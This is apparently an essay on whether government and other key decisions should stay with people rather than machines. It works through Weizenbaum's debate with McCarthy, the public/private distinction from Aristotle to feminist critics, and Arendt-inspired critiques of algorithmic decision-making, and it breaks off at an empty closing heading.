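# Keeping human affairs under human control: arguments for reserving key decisions to people rather than machines

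## What it means to reserve a decision for people

Political philosophers and computer ethicists have long argued that some decisions belong to people even where a machine could make them as well or better. The usual examples are government decisions, such as sentencing an offender, passing a budget, or taking away a family's income. Some proponents appeal to the difference between public and private life, others to what it means to act in other people's name, to responsibility, to what a person facing judgment can claim from whoever judges them, or to the value of a people governing itself. Critics answer that a wrong decision does just as much harm when a human makes it, and that refusing to use a better machine also harms people.

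Public bodies already use such machines. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that determine who is eligible for services and filter the information citizens see. AI-mediated governance is the use of AI systems to prepare, make or carry out the decisions of public bodies. The philosopher John Danaher uses a more pointed term, algocracy, for government in which algorithms structure or make the decisions. Because his definition includes structuring decisions, it covers software that only sorts a caseworker's files, so that she opens some on Monday and never gets to others.

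### The claim

A reserved decision is one that a person must make, however well a machine could make it. If sentencing software still makes too many mistakes, that is a good reason to employ human judges now. But it isn't a reason to reserve sentencing in this sense, because it would no longer apply once the software improved enough.

The "must" is moral. Statutes can also require a human decision-maker, but a legislature needs a reason to write such a rule, and people disagree about the reasons. The claim also assumes that somebody should make the decision. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who gave the debate its modern form, granted to a critic in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either. A person who thinks that no office should ever cut off a poor family would object equally to a cut made by a kind official.

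Machines can still play a large part in a decision reserved for people, so it matters how much they do. For example, an office that pays child benefit might suspect a family of hiding income.

- The machine may inform the decision. It shows an official that deposits in the family's bank account exceed the income they declared, and does no more.
- It may recommend a decision. The same screen now advises the official to stop the payments.
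- It may decide subject to a human veto. Payments stop on Friday unless an official cancels the order first.
- It may decide alone. Payments stop, a letter goes out, and no official opens the file unless the family complains.

Reserving a decision for people means that a machine may inform it but may not make it alone. It is less clear whether a machine may recommend a decision, or make one that an official can veto. If a machine recommends stopping a family's payments, nothing happens to the family until an official acts. If the machine's decision takes effect unless the official vetoes it, the family loses the money when the official is ill, busy or indifferent. Under either arrangement, the official's approval can become a formality. A right of appeal does not amount to a veto, because the family's rent may be overdue by the time a person reads the appeal.

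In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) drew from the book a test that would make a human veto meaningful. A competent manager understands the basis of the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Buchanan also thought a program less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

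### Tasks and authority

A person can insist on human judges and still welcome self-driving cars. Judges have authority over people, which is the power to change what others must do, may do or can claim, whether or not they agree. A self-driving car makes thousands of small decisions, some with lives at stake, but it automates a task without changing what anyone owes or has a right to.

Weizenbaum had automated tasks himself. Before MIT, he worked at General Electric on a system that read magnetic characters off paper checks for the Bank of America. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Berry's (2023) history of Weizenbaum's work, banks needed the system because the number of checks Americans wrote each year had doubled to eight billion between 1943 and 1952, too many to process by hand. Such a machine may put clerks out of work, which is serious, but it gives no orders to the people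 whose checks it reads.

Whether a decision is an exercise of authority does not depend on how much is at stake. A parking fine is an exercise of authority even though it rarely ruins anyone, while faulty brakes can kill but involve no authority. Some uses of authority can still be left to machines. Drivers must obey traffic lights or face legal penalties, yet few people want police officers back at every junction, presumably because people set the rule beforehand and the light only applies it to whoever arrives. The presence of authority is therefore a reason to ask whether a decision should be reserved for people, but it does not settle the question.

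### Supposing that the machine does as well

An instrumental argument for reserving a decision to people is that they will get better results. For example, an experienced official may notice an unusual circumstance that the form left out, or software trained on old cases may repeat old prejudices. This argument no longer applies if machines do better. An intrinsic argument does not depend on better results. If a convicted man is entitled to be sentenced by another person, he loses something when a machine sentences him, even if the sentence is the same.

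People mix the two, often in one paragraph. We can separate them by supposing that the machine decides at least as accurately and fairly as a person, and asking what remains of the case for leaving the decision to the person. This equal-performance assumption is a way to test arguments, and one can use it without believing it.

The idea that machines could have practical skill in governing is less fanciful than it was. Engin and colleagues describe AI systems that plan, adapt to context and pursue goals over a series of actions, in ways that begin to resemble this skill. They regard it as unresolved whether such systems really have it, so they base their case for a "non-delegable core" of decisions on accountability rather than on machine incapacity.

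*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) uses a similar device. If the case for learning rests only on the faults of present systems, each technical improvement weakens it, so Yao imagines a "perfect AI" that carries out any specified task without error. Yao also stipulates that this AI has no rightful authority to choose purposes or decide whose interests count. That may be harmless in a paper about education, but in an argument about government it would assume the conclusion, because the dispute is over whether a machine could ever rightfully hold such authority. A fair test has to grant the machine good judgment about ends as well as means, and leave the question of its authority open.

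Even this generous test does not catch every instrumental argument. Yao's main worry is that institutions whose output keeps improving may lose the people who could explain, challenge or repair it, a process Yao calls capacity dissolution. A machine could match human officials case by case and still cause this loss over twenty years. This argument for human decision is instrumental because it concerns results and would no longer apply if the skills survived in some other way. But equal accuracy alone does not answer it, since one must also suppose that the skills survive.

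The intrinsic argument for human decision is also harder to defend when the machine is more accurate than the official. If the two are equally good, the argument only has to break a tie. But if the machine wrongly stops one family's benefit in a thousand and officials wrongly stop one in fifty, a defender of human decision has to say how many more families may lose their rent money so that a person can decide. Engin and colleagues, who want to keep human authority in place, accept that a state also fails the people it serves when it declines to use a capable system.

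### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and what a judge knows

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their own words back into questions. The program understood nothing, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage on courts that *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes at length, Weizenbaum admits that computers can make judicial decisions, if only in the sense that they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways. They may sometimes even get the "correct" answer. He argues that people still ought not to give them such tasks, because the answer would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

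That looks like an intrinsic argument, but on the same page Weizenbaum writes that nobody now has any way of making computers wise, and so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this prohibition depend on the state of the technology, so an engineer could read it as a reason to try to make computers wise.

Both sentences rest on a claim about knowledge. In his reply to McCarthy, a founder of AI research who worked at Stanford, Weizenbaum argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge of the world through a history quite unlike a human upbringing, so its intelligence would remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. He insisted that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. The two men were arguing about psychiatry, but the point also applies to judges. A judge knows something about fear, temptation and shame from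 having lived a human life, and in Weizenbaum's view a machine could not gain that knowledge in the same way.

McCarthy (1976) disagreed in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He pointed out that people who are deaf, mute and blind experience the world very differently, yet those who overcome their handicaps arrive at a view of it surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can manage with far less sensory input than one might think. But it seems weaker than McCarthy took it to be, because these people have human bodies and needs and grew up among other humans, which is the history Weizenbaum had in mind.

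McCarthy's other observation was more damaging to Weizenbaum's case. Weizenbaum had called work toward computer psychiatry obscene, and McCarthy thought this verdict rested on Weizenbaum's supposed proof that computers are alien. If so, the verdict loses its support when the proof fails. Buchanan showed the same structure by summarizing the book as an informal argument, which runs roughly as follows.

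1. It is wrong for us to cause anyone to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong for us to set computers to tasks that call for understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

The "ought not" in Weizenbaum's conclusion depends on the "cannot" in the middle of his argument. He proposed a moral limit that was supposed to hold even where the machine could do the job, but he based it on something the machine could not do.

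The second premise could still stand, because the equal-performance assumption covers only the quality of the machine's decisions, not its understanding. A machine might conceivably fix the right sentence every time while understanding nothing about the man it sends to prison. A defender would then have to explain why a correct decision from something without understanding treats a person as less than whole, and the argument would depend on the first premise. Buchanan doubted that this premise, in its present form, could support the argument, because "whole person" is a vague notion and people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous units, as when officials count votes.

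Weizenbaum had one objection that did not assume any limit on what machines can do. He wrote to McCarthy that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do the culture too much harm. Lobotomy, he pointed out, also "cures" certain disorders. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality has not cured that person. His reply points to a weakness in the test. If every loss counts as part of the result, people can object only to bad results, and intrinsic arguments disappear by definition. The equal-performance assumption therefore covers only the accuracy and fairness of the decision and leaves other losses to be argued over separately.

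Weizenbaum mostly left people to decide by conscience which tasks were off limits to computers, and to have the courage to refuse them. Buchanan fairly objected that nobody can inspect another person's conscience. He preferred the mathematician Norbert Wiener's advice to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave to the computer the things that belong to it. That advice is hard to dispute, mostly because it leaves open which things belong to people and which to computers.

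### Four cases

Arguments for reserving decisions for people are better tested against particular decisions than against slogans. For example, an office stops a family's benefit on suspicion of fraud. A judge sets the length of a convicted man's prison sentence. A parliament divides a fixed budget, so more money for hospitals means less for schools. A family decides whether an ageing parent should stay at home with help, move in with a daughter or go into a care home.

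| Decision | Coercion | Conflict of values | Whom it binds | Who may complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit | The state withholds money and may demand repayment | Mostly over how much suspicion is enough | One family | The family, to the office and then a tribunal or court |
| Fixing a sentence | The state locks a person up | Punishment, mercy, public safety, like treatment of like cases | The convicted person | The convicted person, and in many countries the prosecutor, to a higher court |
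| Dividing a budget | Indirect, through taxes and the services people lose | The whole substance of the decision | Everyone, including those who voted against the majority | Any citizen, mainly to other voters |
| Arranging a parent's care | None by the state in the ordinary case, though relatives can press hard | Safety, independence, money, the children's own lives | The parent and the relatives who take on the work | The parent first, then the rest of the family |

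It also makes more sense to say that a machine performs as well as a person when the decision is about the benefit than when it is about the prison sentence. The family either hid income or did not, later evidence often shows which, and anyone with the records can compare officials' errors with the software's. With the sentence, researchers can count how many released prisoners offend again, but no later event shows whether a man deserved four years.

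In the budget case, citizens disagree about what a good outcome would be, so there is no neutral measure on which parliament and the machine could score equally. One can still stipulate that the machine's budget is as wise and fair as the best that parliament would have passed, but this may already settle the political question it was supposed to leave open.

Like parliament, the family has no neutral way to score its options, but it has the advantage that the people who must live with the arrangement are few, know one another and can change it next month. The family also does not govern its members as a state does. A parent of sound mind can refuse the care home, and when the parent no longer can, a relative who knows them decides. The family is therefore a useful test case for arguments about reserving decisions to people. If an argument supports reserving the care decision as strongly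 as the budget, it may be a good argument, but it is not specifically about government.

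## The public and the private: the distinction and its critics

People who want humans to keep control of government often do not object to a machine running a warehouse or planning a family's meals. The oldest way to state the difference is to call government public and these other activities private. If the distinction holds, it might explain why a government budget needs human decision-makers and a care arrangement perhaps does not. But people have used the two words in quite different senses, and some critics think the distinction has hidden power more than it has explained it.

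### Household and city

Aristotle opens *Politics* by arguing that forms of rule differ in kind, not just in the number of subjects. Some Greeks thought that ruling was a single skill. In their view, a master ruled a few people, a household manager more, and a king or statesman more still, so a small state was much the same as a great household. Aristotle argues that a household is a monarchy because it has one head, while constitutional rule is the government of free and equal people, who take turns ruling and being ruled.

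The family and the city also have different purposes. The family meets everyday needs, while the city grows out of the same basic needs but continues for the sake of a good life. Aristotle connects both communities with speech, which lets humans say what is just and unjust, while other animals can only signal pleasure and pain.

If governing were household management on a larger scale, the best manager would have the best claim to govern, and a machine that managed better than any minister would have a better claim still. Aristotle was willing to hand over the household. He notes that masters who could afford it left the house to a steward and occupied themselves with philosophy or politics, and he imagines that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. But he mentions no steward who takes a citizen's turn in office. One could extend his thought to argue that a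 machine cannot take such a turn, because whoever takes one must afterwards live under the next person's rule. This would be an intrinsic argument, but it fits modern government badly, since a career official in a benefits office may never live on benefits.

Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), made the contrast much sharper. In her account of the Greeks, need drove people to live together in households, and necessity governed everything they did there. The head of the household commanded his family and slaves, by force if he had to. He was free only because he could leave the house and join his peers in the city, or polis, where nobody commanded anybody. Aristotle has citizens take turns ruling and being ruled, whereas Arendt confines command and obedience to the household. By her standard, an office that orders a family to repay a benefit is not engaged in public activity, whether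 a person or a machine makes the decision.

Arendt describes the public realm as a space where equals appear before one another and speak and act together, which she calls action. They share a common world, which she compares to a table that both joins and separates the people sitting around it. Each of them sees this world from a different position, and she holds that no common measure of their views is possible. This helps explain why the budget case lacks a neutral measure. If she is right, better data would not supply one, because the citizens' different positions are part of what they are arguing about.

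Arendt thought that modern states had lost the distinction between public and private. In the ancient world, providing for life was each household's own concern, and "political economy" would have been a contradiction in terms. Modern nations treat it as a collective task, which she describes as a "gigantic, nation-wide administration of housekeeping". She calls this new realm, which is neither private nor public, "the social". People in it are expected to behave predictably, and its technical tool is statistics, in which an individual deed can appear only as a deviation. Software that flags a family because its deposits resemble those of earlier fraudsters would be a good example of this statistical treatment.

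The social has its own form of government, bureaucracy, which Arendt calls rule by nobody and warns can be extremely tyrannical. She applied the phrase to offices staffed by people, though it also seems to fit automated government well. Restoring a human official would therefore not solve the problem she described. A reader who accepted the whole chapter might even conclude that housekeeping is the one part of government we should gladly give to machines.

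### Freedom as private independence

Arendt thought that people need four walls to hide behind, and that a life spent entirely in front of others becomes shallow. But the Greeks, as she described them, regarded a man who lived only at home as deprived of the best part of life. Liberals, by contrast, came to see the home, and private life generally, as the place where a person is free.

Benjamin Constant gave the classic statement of the change in his 1819 lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. Ancient citizens voted on laws, decided on war and peace, and judged their own magistrates, but they had almost no independence in private. A Spartan musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the authorities. Modern people want to speak, work, worship, trade and travel without asking permission, and their share in sovereignty is mostly illusory. Constant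 thought that the older liberty could not return. States had grown so large that one citizen's will no longer made a visible difference, and commerce kept people busy. Modern citizens had also lost the leisure that slavery provided, without which, he says, 20,000 Athenians could never have spent every day in the public square. Levy (2019) points out in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns* that the ancient idea had inspired much of the ideology of the French Revolution, so Constant was also explaining a recent disaster.

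Constant compares representative government to hiring a steward. "Poor men look after their own business; rich men hire stewards," he says, and modern nations behave like the rich men. Aristotle had described a steward who runs the household so that his master has time for politics. Constant reverses the roles, having the steward handle politics so that citizens have time for their own affairs. If government is a job that busy people can hire someone else to do, it is harder to see why the steward has to be human.

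Constant attached conditions to delegation. Prudent owners, he said, stay informed about their business, watch their stewards closely and dismiss the bad ones. He also expected rulers to offer to take responsibility for making people happy, and told his audience to refuse. He compared someone who gives up political liberty because his private life is pleasant to a man who lives upstairs and doesn't care that the house stands on sand. These are instrumental reasons for keeping control, and a machine that citizens could understand, watch and dismiss might satisfy them. But Constant denied that happiness is our only aim. He thought that looking after public affairs enlarges people's minds, a benefit they would lose if they left those affairs entirely to even a perfect steward.

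John Stuart Mill gave the liberal distinction between public and private its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that conduct that mainly concerns himself is his own business. Because this distinction depends on whom an act affects, it also applies within the home. Mill complained that the state was neglecting its duty to control men's power over their wives and children, which people mistook for part of the men's own liberty. For a liberal of this kind, the main task is to limit power, whoever or whatever exercises it. A rule against searching bank accounts without cause protects a family from both an official and a computer program, although the program could search every account in the country within hours.

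In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), Jürgen Habermas described how private people came together in the coffee houses, salons and newspapers of eighteenth-century Europe to argue about what their governments did. Neither the Greek nor the liberal scheme captures this public sphere well. It belongs neither to the state, which it criticizes, nor to the market. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), disputes the form Habermas gave the idea but thinks democratic theory needs it because it distinguishes state offices, markets and democratic associations from one another. Under this distinction, a newspaper campaign about a benefits office's mistakes is part of the public sphere, while the office itself is part of the state.

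### Several distinctions with one name

The sociologist Paul Starr (1988) observed that many things seem to be both public and private. One explanation is that speakers have different contrasts in mind. Jeff Weintraub, in his opening chapter of *Public and Private in Thought and Practice* (1996), sorted these contrasts into four groups. Economists and many liberals contrast government with the market. Thinkers who follow Aristotle and Arendt contrast the community of citizens with everything else, including government offices. Writers on city life contrast streets, squares and cafés, where strangers mix, with the intimacy of home. Many feminists contrast the family with the world outside it, so that an ordinary paid job counts as public. Weintraub found two simpler ideas beneath these uses: whether a thing is open to view or hidden, and whether it concerns a collective or an individual.

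The family whose benefit stops on suspicion of fraud looks different under each contrast.

| What "public" is contrasted with | Is the decision public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The market | Yes | A government office pays the money. If an insurance company stopped a similar payment, the decision would be private |
| Household need, as in Arendt | No | Food and rent are at stake, and the office is doing the nation's housekeeping |
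| Individual independence, as in Constant and Mill | Yes, but it reaches into private life | The office uses state power, and the bank account it examines belongs to the family |
| Both state and market, as in Habermas | Not yet | It becomes a public matter when people start to argue about it openly |
| The intimacy of home | Hardly | Claimants in a queue at least meet one another, while a letter reaches each of them alone |
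| The family | Yes, as far as the front door | The money comes from outside, but nobody outside sees who goes without dinner |
| What is hidden | No | The file is confidential, and the program's rules may be too |

A rule that people must make all public decisions would therefore reserve this one for them if "public" means governmental, but not if it has Arendt's meaning. People can easily shift from one meaning to the other. Someone may start from the fact that the government pays and conclude that the freedom of all citizens is at stake in every payment, but that claim needs a separate argument.

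Raymond Geuss, in *Public Goods, Private Goods* (2001), concluded that there is no single distinction between public and private. He worked from three ancient cases. Diogenes the Cynic masturbated in the marketplace, Caesar marched on Rome to defend his personal standing, and Augustine searched his own soul for God. Each case sets something private against something public, but shamelessness, ambition and the inner life have little in common. Geuss thinks we should first ask why we want to draw a distinction in each case. When people call a matter private, they have usually concluded for other reasons that it should be left alone.

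Defenders of human government cannot justify reserving a decision for a person only because it is public. They have to identify something about the decision that justifies this, perhaps that it coerces people or binds those who voted against it. The word "public" is then little more than a convenient label for decisions with that feature.

### What the line hid

Feminist critics had a more serious complaint than vagueness, and they could find much of their evidence in Aristotle. He classes a husband's rule over his wife as constitutional, the kind in which equals take turns ruling, but then says that in marriage the inequality is permanent. In his view, a woman can deliberate, but her deliberation is "without authority", while a slave, whom he calls a living possession, cannot deliberate at all. Besides observing that households and cities work differently, Aristotle needed a theory of natural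 inferiority to explain why most members of the household should never take part in governing the city.

Arendt openly acknowledges that Greek equality presupposed a majority of unequals, and that citizens freed themselves from necessity by ruling over other people. She describes this arrangement without recommending it. But she kept the idea of politics that it had made possible, and a critic may reasonably ask who would do the household work.

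Carole Pateman examined the same problem in liberalism in *Feminist Critiques of the Public/Private Dichotomy* (1983). Locke had separated political power, which requires the consent of free and equal individuals, from a father's power in the family. He also thought that a wife's subjection to her husband had a foundation in nature, so she could hardly count as one of those individuals. Later liberals mainly distinguished the state from the market and overlooked the household. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman argued that the original agreement in social contract stories tacitly included men's right over women, and that marriage law preserved this right. English law, for example, long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because she had supposedly given permanent consent by marrying him.

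Susan Moller Okin, in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), attacked the idea that family life is outside politics. Husbands often have physical and economic power over their wives, and it is still power when nobody outside the house sees it. The state has also shaped the family all along, by deciding who may marry, who owns what and who gets the children after a divorce, so it makes little sense to ask whether it should start to interfere. Children get their first idea of justice from watching how their parents treat each other. And women, who do most of the unpaid work at home, have less time and energy for a career or for parliament, which helps to keep them out of positions of power.

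The distinction can also hide what people in the same position have in common. According to *The Public/Private Distinction*, a study of legal ideology, legal practices based on the distinction both legitimate inequality and keep people from recognizing it, so they experience social dislocation as personal trouble. A family that loses its benefit through a software fault may well blame bad luck until it meets other families who lost theirs the same way.

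In *Justice: On Relating Private and Public* (1981), Hanna Pitkin asked what Arendt's citizens would talk about all day if they could not discuss hunger, work or property. They reminded her of little boys clamoring for attention. In *The Attack of the Blob* (1998), she turned to "the social", which Arendt describes as growing and devouring other realms, like a monster in a science-fiction film. Pitkin objected that people had made the institutions Arendt was describing and could change them, and thought Arendt of all writers should have wanted to say so. The same objection applies to talk of what "the algorithm" has done to claimants, because people in a ministry chose the program and signed the contract.

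Machines affect one part of the feminist case, the argument about labor. If ancient citizens were free because slaves and wives did the work, the self-working tools Aristotle imagined could in principle free everyone. Arendt warned that removing necessity does not automatically produce freedom and may only make it harder to tell the two apart. Such tools would also do little about domination. A daughter who controls her father's money and decides where he will live has power over him even if machines do his housework.

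### Redrawing the line

Okin objected to privacy that mainly protected the strongest person in the house, but she did not want to abolish privacy. A defender of the distinction can concede that the old line between public and private was drawn in the wrong place, with the wrong people on each side, and still think there should be one.

Fraser would leave the line between public and private open to argument. In her view, nobody can say in advance which matters are of common concern, and people have to settle this through debate. Feminists did so when they persuaded others that wife-beating was not just a quarrel between husband and wife. Her account explains how a private matter becomes public, but an office today could not use it to work out which of its decisions a person must make.

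Pitkin offered a more definite test. She argued that people enter public life when they have to say "I am entitled to" instead of "I want", because a claim of right appeals to standards that others share. By this test, the family's rent is as fit a subject for politics as war and peace. But if the office replies that the family scored 83 out of 100 for risk, it has stated a fact about its own procedure without telling the family whether they were entitled to the money.

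Nicole Dewandre, who has advised the European Commission, kept Arendt's contrast between freedom and necessity but dropped its association with particular places and sexes. She distinguishes public from private relations by what is at stake in them. A relation is public when people meet as equals and each appears to the others as a particular person. It is private when someone is treated only as an identity number, a set of skills or a function such as consumer or parent, even if the other party is a government office. By this test the stopped benefit is usually private, because the office is dealing with a case number, and it would still be private if a hurried official replaced the program. A hearing where the family speaks and an official has to answer might be public.

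Dewandre's proposal frees the distinction from the subjection of women, which is a gain, but it has drawbacks. We ordinarily call a benefits office public because it acts with the power of the state, and that power is a good reason to watch it, however impersonally it treats people. The proposal also makes being treated as a number sound like a failure, but people sometimes want to be treated that way, as in Buchanan's example of counting votes. A claimant in a small town may also prefer an office where nobody knows anything about her brother.

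The redrawn distinction also does not exclude machines by itself. Dewandre allows organizations and states to take part in public relations, and she distinguishes such agents from mere artefacts by how they interact with others rather than by their essence. A machine that regarded others as its equals and needed their recognition to know who it was would seem to qualify. Present systems may be far from that, but if so, the objection to them is about what they lack, as Weizenbaum's was.

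### What "keep the two distinct" can still mean

After these criticisms, the slogan cannot mean that justice does not apply inside the home or that food and rent are not political matters. But Aristotle's main point, that skill at managing people's affairs does not give anyone the authority to rule them, does not depend on his views on women and slaves. A son may run his mother's household superbly and still have no right to govern her neighbors. Similarly, allocating hospital beds well does not give a program the right to set the hospital's budget. The equal-performance assumption makes it tempting to infer authority from good performance, and Aristotle's point blocks that inference. It doesn't show that humans have an authority no machine could have, which a case for reserving the budget decision to people would still have to establish.

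The slogan can also mean that government and family life answer to different standards. A government office that stops a family's benefit owes them reasons they can check against a common rule, and it must treat the next family the same way. A daughter who takes in her father owes him honesty and respect, but she does not have to make the same offer to every old man. Each standard does harm when applied in the other setting. An official who favours his relatives is corrupt, and a daughter who ranks her parents by need score misunderstands the relationship. Michael Walzer's theory of separate spheres of justice applies this idea to money, office and much else.

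Software makes it easier to confuse the public and the private, because the same product can serve both. A daughter might install sensors in her father's flat so she will know if he falls. The sensors also record who sleeps there, which a benefits office might want to know when it checks whether he lives alone. If the family and the state are to stay distinct, the office should not get that record merely because it exists.

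## Arendt's account of political action, applied to machine decisions

Good management gives nobody the right to rule, but that doesn't explain why people should govern themselves if a machine could do it for them. Arendt's account of politics suggests a reason that doesn't depend on who would govern better. She thought politics was an activity that people can only carry on together. If someone or something else makes their decisions for them, however competently, they lose that activity. The machines she worried about in 1958 were mostly in factories, but later writers have applied her ideas to software that makes decisions.

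### Labor, work and action

Arendt distinguished three kinds of activity, and a village school has examples of each.

| Activity | What people do | At the school | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Keep bodies alive, over and over | The cook makes lunch | Nothing, since the children eat it |
| Work | Build things that last | Bricklayers put up the walls | A building that may outlive them |
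| Action | Speak and act directly with one another | Parents hear that the school will close, call a meeting and start a campaign | No product, but a story that people can tell |

The same person can labor, work and act. A cook labors in the kitchen and acts when she speaks up at a meeting. Arendt also held that every human activity contains an element of action, to the extent that people show initiative in it.

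Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades and free people from labor, their oldest burden. She was alarmed that they had come to see every occupation, even a prime minister's, as a job that keeps society going. By the time they were freed from labor, they would have forgotten what they wanted that freedom for.

### Plurality, natality and judgment

Action is possible because people are alike enough to understand one another and different enough to have something to say. Arendt calls this condition plurality. If every member of a parliament were a copy of the same person, debate would be pointless and one of them could pass the budget alone. A list of qualities doesn't capture how people differ. We can know what a member is from her age, party and district, but we learn who she is only from how she speaks and acts among others.

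Natality is the capacity to begin something new, which people have because each was born a newcomer to the world. While working on *The Human Condition*, Arendt enthusiastically followed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, in which citizens formed their own councils. A forecast based on the previous ten years of Hungarian politics would hardly have included the councils.

Arendt uses "judgment" to mean assessing a particular case when no rule settles it. She took the idea from Kant's writing on beauty. Nobody can prove that a flower is beautiful, yet someone who calls it beautiful expects others to agree. A voter who wonders whether a minister resigned from honor or from cowardice is in a similar position. She has to imagine how the resignation looked to his colleagues, his opponents and the people his policy hurt, and considering more of their viewpoints improves her verdict.

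### Human affairs and the wish to make them

When someone acts, other people with plans of their own respond to the act, resist it or turn it into something else. Arendt calls these connections the "web" of human relationships, and she says that the realm of human affairs, strictly speaking, consists of it. She took the phrase "human affairs" from Plato, who thought such affairs deserved no great seriousness because the people in them looked like puppets moved by a god. Arendt thought he had noticed something real, because we can often say who started a series of events, but nobody is the author of the outcome. For example, a minister may begin a school reform that teachers, parents and the next minister turn into something she never intended.

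According to Arendt, philosophers since Plato have found this intolerable and have tried to replace action with making. A carpenter has a plan, works alone and controls the table from start to finish. Plato's philosopher-king is supposed to treat the city in the same way, as if its troubles came from a lack of knowledge that one wise man could supply. Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to Arendt's book, points out that the comparison is wrong because it treats people as passive raw material, which a craftsman forces to fit his model. She cites Mussolini's admiring remark that Lenin had worked in men as other artists work in marble or metal.

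Arendt saw evidence of the change in Greek, which had two verbs for acting. *Archein* meant to begin or lead, and *prattein* meant to carry something through. A leader started an enterprise and depended on others to join in and finish it. Later *archein* came to mean ruling, and the two halves of action became separate jobs, with one person giving orders and others executing them. An office divides the job in much the same way when a program picks which payments to stop and clerks send the letters.

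Arendt's charge against the whole tradition is too sweeping. It fits Plato much better than Constant or Mill, who wanted to limit rulers and had no plan for an ideal city. But it fits the idea of a governing machine very well. Someone who wants software to divide the budget because it would know more than parliament is, like Plato with his philosopher-kings, treating citizens' disagreement as a shortage of information.

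### Herzog on algorithmic decisions

In *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), the political philosopher Lisa Herzog used plurality, natality and judgment to examine decisions made by algorithms. She said her concerns would remain even if engineers had solved every problem of bias and unfairness, so her premise is close to the equal-performance assumption.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. In older software, programmers write out all the steps. In machine learning, the program develops its own procedure by trial and error, using feedback about which answers were right. A spam filter may learn to sort most mail correctly by counting words such as "click" and "guarantee", without taking into account what any message means.

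Herzog argues first from plurality. An algorithm handles a person as a set of data points and compares them with other people's. More data, she argues, would not fit the decision to the individual but only produce narrower categories, built from what the software happens to record. An online shop, for example, recommends a novel because customers with similar purchases bought it. But book lovers who talk in a real shop may persuade one another to read something unlike anything they have read before, and may even found a club.

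Algorithms contrast with natality because they learn patterns from old data and project them into the future. If graduates of one university did well at a firm, its hiring program will predict that the next ones will too. This is useful when an organization wants to go on as before. But the treatment of drug addiction changed when people stopped seeing it as merely a medical problem and looked at addicts' social circumstances. In Herzog's view, that change took political struggle, and no program could have started it.

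An algorithm needs a goal and a measure of success, and computers are so good at games because games have both. A social worker often has to use judgment to work out with the client what the help is supposed to achieve. People can also try to convince one another, but Herzog saw no sense in trying to convince an algorithm. One can only guess which inputs will produce the desired result.

Part of this argument is out of date. Herzog was describing software built for a single task, which could invent a recipe but not notice that the dinner guests were unhappy and would rather order pizza and talk. A general-purpose chatbot can now make that suggestion. It also responds to objections in ordinary language, sometimes by changing its answer. It is debatable whether it has then been convinced, but a case for leaving decisions to people should not rest on the claim that machines can never change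 the subject or respond to objections.

Another part of Herzog's argument depends less on such limits. She calls an encounter an "Arendtian practice" when people meet as equals and exchange views, so that something new can come of it. One example is patients campaigning together to change a health system. She values these practices in themselves, and also because a democracy is unlikely to last if its citizens never experience them. Even a perfectly accurate machine ends the practice when it takes over a decision that people used to discuss. Because each new system may look harmless, a society could lose many of these encounters without deciding to. Herzog expects the losses to fall on junior staff and people who depend on public services, since executives are unlikely to automate their own meetings.

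Her division of labor is fairly moderate. Algorithms can take repetitive tasks where the facts are settled, the goal is agreed and success is easy to recognize. People should keep decisions that call for attention to individual differences, that may require a fresh start, or whose goal is in dispute. She also allows collaboration. For example, a program might collect many people's judgments and display the pattern, provided that people then discuss what it means.

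Other considerations can outweigh these, and in an emergency speed may matter more. Herzog also acknowledges that officials have prejudices and private interests, so she would often prefer to have a varied group of people talk a case over face to face. Replacing software with a single caseworker would not meet that standard.

### Where the judgment goes

In a 1971 essay on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked secret history of American policy in Vietnam, Arendt wrote that the officials responsible "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum took up the contrast, and critics of AI have repeated it ever since. Daniel Stader argued in 2024 that it is misleading, because calculation never takes the place of judgment. In his view, the officials wrongly judged that their figures were good enough to represent the war.

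Software likewise depends on people to decide what it is for, which data to feed it and what its output means. In a benefits office, someone has to decide which deposits count as income and how high a score must be before the office acts. The program then applies those choices unchanged, even to unusual cases. Stader therefore holds that people can use its output only as a prejudice, which he defines, following Arendt, as a judgment that once rested on experience and that people now apply without rechecking. He doesn't object to prejudices as such, because nobody could get through a day without them. He asks offices to disclose the human judgments behind a program, and cares less about its inner mathematics.

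If he is right, automating an office moves judgment from caseworkers, who judged every week with the files in front of them, to a handful of designers, who judge once, before any family has applied. This supports Herzog's worry about lost occasions for discussion, though it undercuts the idea that machines judge in our place.

Stader's claim that machines cannot judge is shakier. He tested Delphi, an early research program trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from online workers. It labeled killing a tyrant wrong, but killing a "Tyrant" with a capital letter okay. His diagnosis matters more than the slip. Like Weizenbaum, he argued from what machines lack, saying that Delphi had statistics instead of a judge's reasons and had no purposes of its own.

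### The benefit and the budget

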